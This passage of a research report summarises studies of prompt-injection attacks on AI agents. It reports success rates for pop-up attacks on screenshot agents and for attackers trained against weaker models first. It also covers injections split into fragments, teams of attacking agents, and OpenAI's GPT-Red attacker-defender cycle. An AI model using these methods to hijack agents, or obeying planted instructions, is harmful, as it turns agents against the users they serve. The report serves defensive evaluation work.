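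Much of that success did not depend on adaptation. Without any defence, fixed pop-ups already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time against the two kinds of agent, and most defences barely reduced these rates. Adaptation made the clearest difference against SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots. With SnapGuard in place, the fixed attack succeeded 24.3% and 15.9% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 78.3% and 80.6% of the time.

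Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their attack pages. Attack success fell to 0%, from 91.5% for screenshot-only agents and 87.0% for the others. However, false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The starting rates match those for the fixed pages, so the zeros probably don't measure how the retrained detector would perform against a new adaptive attack.

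All these agents used small open models, so the benchmark does not directly measure the robustness of GPT-5.6.

### New attackers against GPT-5.6 and later models

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test of GPT-5.6's exploitability in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker against two versions of the model, Luna and Terra. They used a benchmark of 560 cases in which an agent shops, works with software projects or handles everyday tasks. OpenAI's announcement gives its results for a third version, Sol.

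| Target | Attacker's training | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Directly against Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Against weaker models first, ending with Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Directly against Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Against weaker models first, ending with Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | The attacker trained on Terra, unchanged | 21.4% | 47.3% |

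Direct training failed because the small attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The same attacker did much better after practising on weaker models. An evaluator who stopped after direct training could have concluded that both models were perfectly robust.

In a game scored only on whether attacks succeed, exploitability is at least about 0.70 for Luna and 0.18 for Terra, based on the success rates per attempt.

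The attacker had trained on the benchmark's software cases, but it also succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 29.9% of cases on a separate benchmark. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the versions, scenarios and settings differ. Yin and colleagues ran the models at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used roughly the equivalent of high effort.

Other results suggest that OpenAI's models have improved but still have weaknesses. *Divide and Inject* (2026), which tests planted instructions split into fragments, gives these attack success rates:

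| Setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 66.7% | 37.0% |
| GitHub, a site for software projects | 44.4% | 7.4% |
| Slack, a workplace messaging service | 37.0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with only 27 cases per model in each setting, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Attackers that adapt also succeed much more often against GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI used an early version of GPT-Red in training it. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% of 1,024 web tasks, while an attacker that could make up to 64 attempts and revise the injection succeeded on 65.23%. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 2.05% to 30.66%.

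Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, found that measured robustness also depends on which model writes the attacks. They ran teams of attacking agents that shared notes and tried to make a defender take an unrelated action. The action was usually harmless, so the test measured whether models follow planted instructions, not whether they recognise harm. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each defender withstood 150 attempts:

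| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfect against the weaker Gemini attackers, but it withstood only 66% of scenarios against a copy of itself with the full budget of 320 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6, and they switched off the protections Gemini has outside the model. Their results still show how a low success rate for GPT-Red could rise with a more capable attacker or a larger budget.

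### Whether attack and defence will keep improving together

OpenAI expects GPT-Red to start a cycle in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, which then makes the next model more robust. Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that the system will be ready to find new kinds of attack as more capable models become available.

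Some evidence supports this expectation. Attackers and defenders both improved in the controlled experiments, and GPT-Red's success rate fell with each successive model OpenAI tested. Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. General improvements in language models may therefore help both sides.

The attacker can stop learning if the defender blocks everything it tries, as happened when Yin and colleagues trained their attacker directly against GPT-5.6. Including older and weaker defenders in the population should make this less likely. GPT-Red also starts from a much more capable model than that attacker did, so it may still find enough successful attacks to learn from.

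Each turn of the flywheel could also fix the latest attacks without making the model much harder for the next attacker to beat. The results for GPT-6-Luna don't rule this out. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, compared with 93.8% against GPT-5.6-Luna, but it had trained only against the older model. When they continued its training against Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, its success rate against that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Further training against GPT-6-Luna could have a similar effect. A fairer comparison would give new attackers the same amount of training against each version.

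Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved", and the independent tests support them. This is consistent with continued improvement, because both players can get better while the defender remains easy to exploit. Kurakin and colleagues recommend adding protections outside the model instead of relying on training alone. OpenAI also plans to keep using human testers, layered safeguards and monitoring alongside GPT-Red. For harmful requests, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many requests), and says that automated testing will continue while GPT-5.6 is in use.
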